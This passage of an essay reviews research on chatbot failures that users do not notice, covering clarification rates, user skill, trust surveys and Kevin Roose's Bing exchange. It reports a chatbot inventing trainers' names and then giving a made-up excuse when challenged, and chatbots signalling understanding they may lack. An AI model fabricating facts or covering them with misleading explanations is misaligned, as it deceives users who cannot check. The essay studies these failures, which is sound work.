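The annotators agreed poorly on both habits, with a kappa of 0.21 for answering without clarifying and 0.20 for silent assumptions. People disagree about when a clarifying question is needed, and the models' labels evidently differed too. The annotators may also have marked the newer replies leniently. If Potts and Sudhof used the same three annotators as before, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped to mark its own replies, and a model that misreads a prompt when answering it may misread it again when marking.

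The label "invisible" is also less well supported in the rerun, because the people who wrote the prompts in 2023 and 2024 never saw the new replies, and nobody knows whether they would have objected.

Still, the rerun improves on the forecast in the paper's earlier version, for which Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 read about 1,000 of the failed conversations and judge whether the same problems would persist with a much more capable model. Claude answered "definitely" or "probably" for 94% of them. The rerun suggests the forecast was too pessimistic about failures in general but more accurate about the habit of answering without asking.

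### Where users do speak up

In the earlier version's analysis, software development was the only common subject that appeared in visible failures much more often than its overall frequency would predict. Creative writing and interface design were linked instead to replies that drifted from the request.

ChatGPT writes as fluently about code as about other subjects. But a programmer can run the code, and if it is wrong the computer often prints an error, which soon reveals a mistake the chatbot didn't mention. Someone who asks for a poem about their grandmother has no such test. This suggests that how easily people can check a reply matters as well as how it is worded.

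This evidence is only suggestive, because programmers differ from other users. Potts and Sudhof point out that programmers tend to be experts who are willing to challenge the machine's replies. Programming also takes a lot of back and forth, and longer conversations contain more visible failures whatever the subject.

The users themselves make a difference too. For *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) annotated about 27,000 WildChat conversations, 1,000 for each month from May 2023 to July 2025. "Fluency" in that title means a user's skill with AI, not the quality of the wording. Before the main analysis, they removed thousands of copies of a viral prompt for making pictures, along with a group of conversations that seems to have come from someone running a bot in an online game's chat group. The second group shows that it can be unclear who the "user" in a log is.

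| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Invisible failures per 100 conversations | about 21 | about 14 |

The most skilled users had more failures, partly because they attempted harder tasks, but they also reacted to far more of them. The last row multiplies the first two to give the number of invisible failures per conversation. The most skilled users had about two-thirds as many as the least skilled, a smaller gap than the 86% and 22% suggest.

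The comparison is also partly circular. The annotating model rated skill from the conversation, treating refining a request over several messages as a sign of skill and passively accepting replies as a sign of low skill. People who object to bad replies will therefore tend to score as skilled, and the failures in their conversations will be visible because they objected. Potts and Sudhof found that skill still predicted visibility after they controlled for conversation length and task difficulty, but those controls don't remove the overlap between the definitions of skill and visibility.

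The same few models produced everyone's replies, but some people questioned the replies and others didn't. If fluent wording were enough to hide a failure, both groups should have missed it.

Sometimes a user has no chance to notice an error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines eight weeks of records from one AI agent system, a personal assistant that runs scheduled jobs, calls other software and sends the results to a person. In 22 incidents, an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a person in usable form. This resembles the failed link behind ChatGPT's praise for Guinzburg's essays. The study covers one system and a small number of incidents, so it can't show how common the problem is.

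### How seldom models ask

Shaikh and colleagues studied how people and chatbots establish that they have understood each other, a process linguists call grounding. They analysed logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, along with conversations in which a person played the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each message, for example as a clarification, a follow-up or a correction.

The chatbots clarified what a user meant in 2% of their messages, whereas users clarified in 6% of theirs. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots. The paper describes models as three times less likely than humans to clarify, but those humans are the users in the same chats, who have a different job from the assistant. Human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their messages.

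The human assistants asked far more follow-up questions than the chatbots did, since their users asked only 1.7 times as many as they did. Their users also reworded or corrected their requests less often. Rewording made up 4% of users' messages to a human assistant and 5% of those to a chatbot, while corrections made up 3% and 18%. However, the people in the human conversations were crowdworkers with set tasks, and it is easier to be clear about a task that someone has written down for you. So the figures don't show that a person in the chatbot's place would have asked more clarifying questions.

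The chatbots tended to add more text instead of asking questions. Shaikh and colleagues classed 45% of chatbot messages as giving more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% of human assistants' messages. The extra text is tedious, but it can protect the user. The chicken stock would have been saved by a reply that gave storage times for both the refrigerator and the freezer, though such a reply would count as excessive.

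The chatbots often announced that they had understood a request, or repeated part of it back, as in "I can help you write a story". Shaikh and colleagues think this offers "a false sense of 'understanding'". DOCTOR did much the same when it printed "YOU SAY" followed by the user's own words. People normally repeat a request to show that they have taken it in, which gives the other person a chance to correct them. But users can't tell from the repeated words "chicken stock" whether the system took the stock to be frozen. The study didn't test whether these acknowledgments made users less likely to spot a misreading. That would be worth knowing, because researchers could easily remove the acknowledgments.

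Misunderstanding also tends to continue once it starts. In WildChat, 12% of users' first messages were attempts to fix a misunderstanding. After one such message, the chance that the next would be another rose to 30%. Users who try to correct a misunderstanding don't always get what they wanted, which may be one reason others leave without trying.

Shaikh and colleagues also collected 1,740 opening prompts from WildChat and tested whether models took the initiative to clarify what the user wanted. One prompt was only "I need to remove a heart", which could be about a drawing, a social media post or an operation. When a prompt called for a clarifying or follow-up question, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked one about 2% of the time. When a program predicted trouble from the prompt and added an instruction to ask, a small Llama model's overall score rose to 54%, more than twice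 the average of the unaided models. Telling models to ask also made a large difference in the laboratory tests of clarifying questions.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Potts and Sudhof's later rerun suggests that newer models skip clarification less often, so the 2% figure may be too low for current ones.

### What people believe about chatbots, and whose advice they take

Logs rarely show what users believe about the system, so researchers have to ask them. *The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 review of how people respond to AI, cites a systematic survey of earlier studies that found users consistently credit artificial agents with beliefs, intentions and goals, even when they acknowledge that the agents have none. They do so most reliably when the system, like ELIZA, produces language and bases its replies on what the user typed. The review also cites evidence that people treat fluent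 output as a sign of understanding even when the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks suggests otherwise.

Saying that users "consistently" believe a chatbot understands them doesn't show how many do, and the share depends a good deal on the survey question. Someone may tick a box for "it understands me" and mean only that the replies are usually on topic.

The more important question for hidden mistakes is whether beliefs about a model's mind change what people do. Colombatto and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study, publishing their plan before they collected the data. Participants rated a language model's mental capacities, then made decisions that they could revise after seeing its advice. Those who credited the model with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with a greater capacity for experience, such as feelings and consciousness,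 were, if anything, less likely to take it.

People who think a chatbot has feelings are often not the ones who act on its wrong answers. This is some evidence against the view that people follow chatbots because they imagine the chatbot has a mind. Weizenbaum worried about both emotional involvement with computers and misplaced trust in their judgment, and his 1966 program, ELIZA, made it natural to treat the two as one problem.

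The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that believing a model is intelligent causes people to follow its advice. Good advice from similar systems in the past could produce both the belief and the tendency to follow. The belief also isn't necessarily mistaken when the model is capable, and the ELIZA effect, in the narrow sense, requires a mistake.

### How people describe finding errors

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, between December 2024 and January 2025. Most of the questions were open-ended. Five respondents had never used a language model. Of the others, 68% said they had come across a hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as plausible fact), 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure.

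More than half of those who had come across one recognized it by the poor quality of the content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers. Another 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. People who use these methods catch an error by comparing the reply with something they already know or with another part of the reply.

One participant felt fairly safe because they mainly had ChatGPT shorten texts they had written themselves. Writers know what their own text was supposed to say, so they can spot a bad summary. Someone who has ChatGPT summarize another person's report to avoid reading it gets equally smooth sentences but has nothing to compare them with. This fits what the logs suggest about programmers and how easily output can be checked.

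Coming across errors left trust unchanged for 49% of the participants, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. Some participants adjusted their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at about 70% or 80% when the answer had to be correct. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and over half reported making mistakes at work because of it.

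In February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, and the published transcript shows him finding an error during the conversation. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) follows the exchange that began when Roose asked who had trained the chatbot. The chatbot named Alice, Bob and Carol, names that textbooks use for imaginary people. Roose asked for their last names and got Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, with a little story about each. He asked whether the names were real only after he couldn't find them on the companies' websites.

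The three trainers' names that Bing's chatbot gave Roose began with A, B and C, a clue from the start that they might be invented. Judging by the transcript, though, Roose's doubts came from looking elsewhere. When he raised them, the chatbot replied that these were not the trainers' real names but the ones they used when talking to it. This gave Roose a ready excuse for the contradiction, whereas Garfinkel's students had to invent their own for their counselor's contradictions. Roose was a reporter trying to see what the chatbot would do, and Roine and colleagues can't say whether he missed the clue in the names or was playing along.

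### Errors that nobody reports

In Ryser's survey, 18% of respondents said they had never come across a hallucination. This figure is hard to interpret because people can't report errors they didn't notice. These respondents may have used ChatGPT for safe tasks, been lucky, or believed everything it told them, and they would have given the same answer in each case. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

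A person who reports many errors may have a bad chatbot or may be good at noticing errors. The most skilled WildChat users had more recorded failures than the least skilled, and they would probably report more in a survey too. Comparing two groups by the number of errors they remember could therefore make it look as if the more careful group had a worse chatbot.

The survey also asked about false statements rather than misread requests, so the person with the chicken stock could truthfully answer that they had never encountered a hallucination. Many people who notice a misreading may not remember it as the machine's error, because rewording a question is so ordinary and they may blame their own phrasing.

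Researchers could partly offset the limits of logs and surveys by showing people their own old conversations and asking what they had meant by each request. Neither Potts and Sudhof nor Ryser and colleagues did this. WildChat's contributors are anonymous, and the survey collected people's memories of their conversations but not the conversations themselves.

Ryser and colleagues included one example of a hallucination in their questionnaire, which was new to a few respondents. One wrote that the example cast doubt on "every answer AI has ever given me". Another had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts and wondered whether to stop using it. Neither could say which earlier answers, if any, had been wrong.
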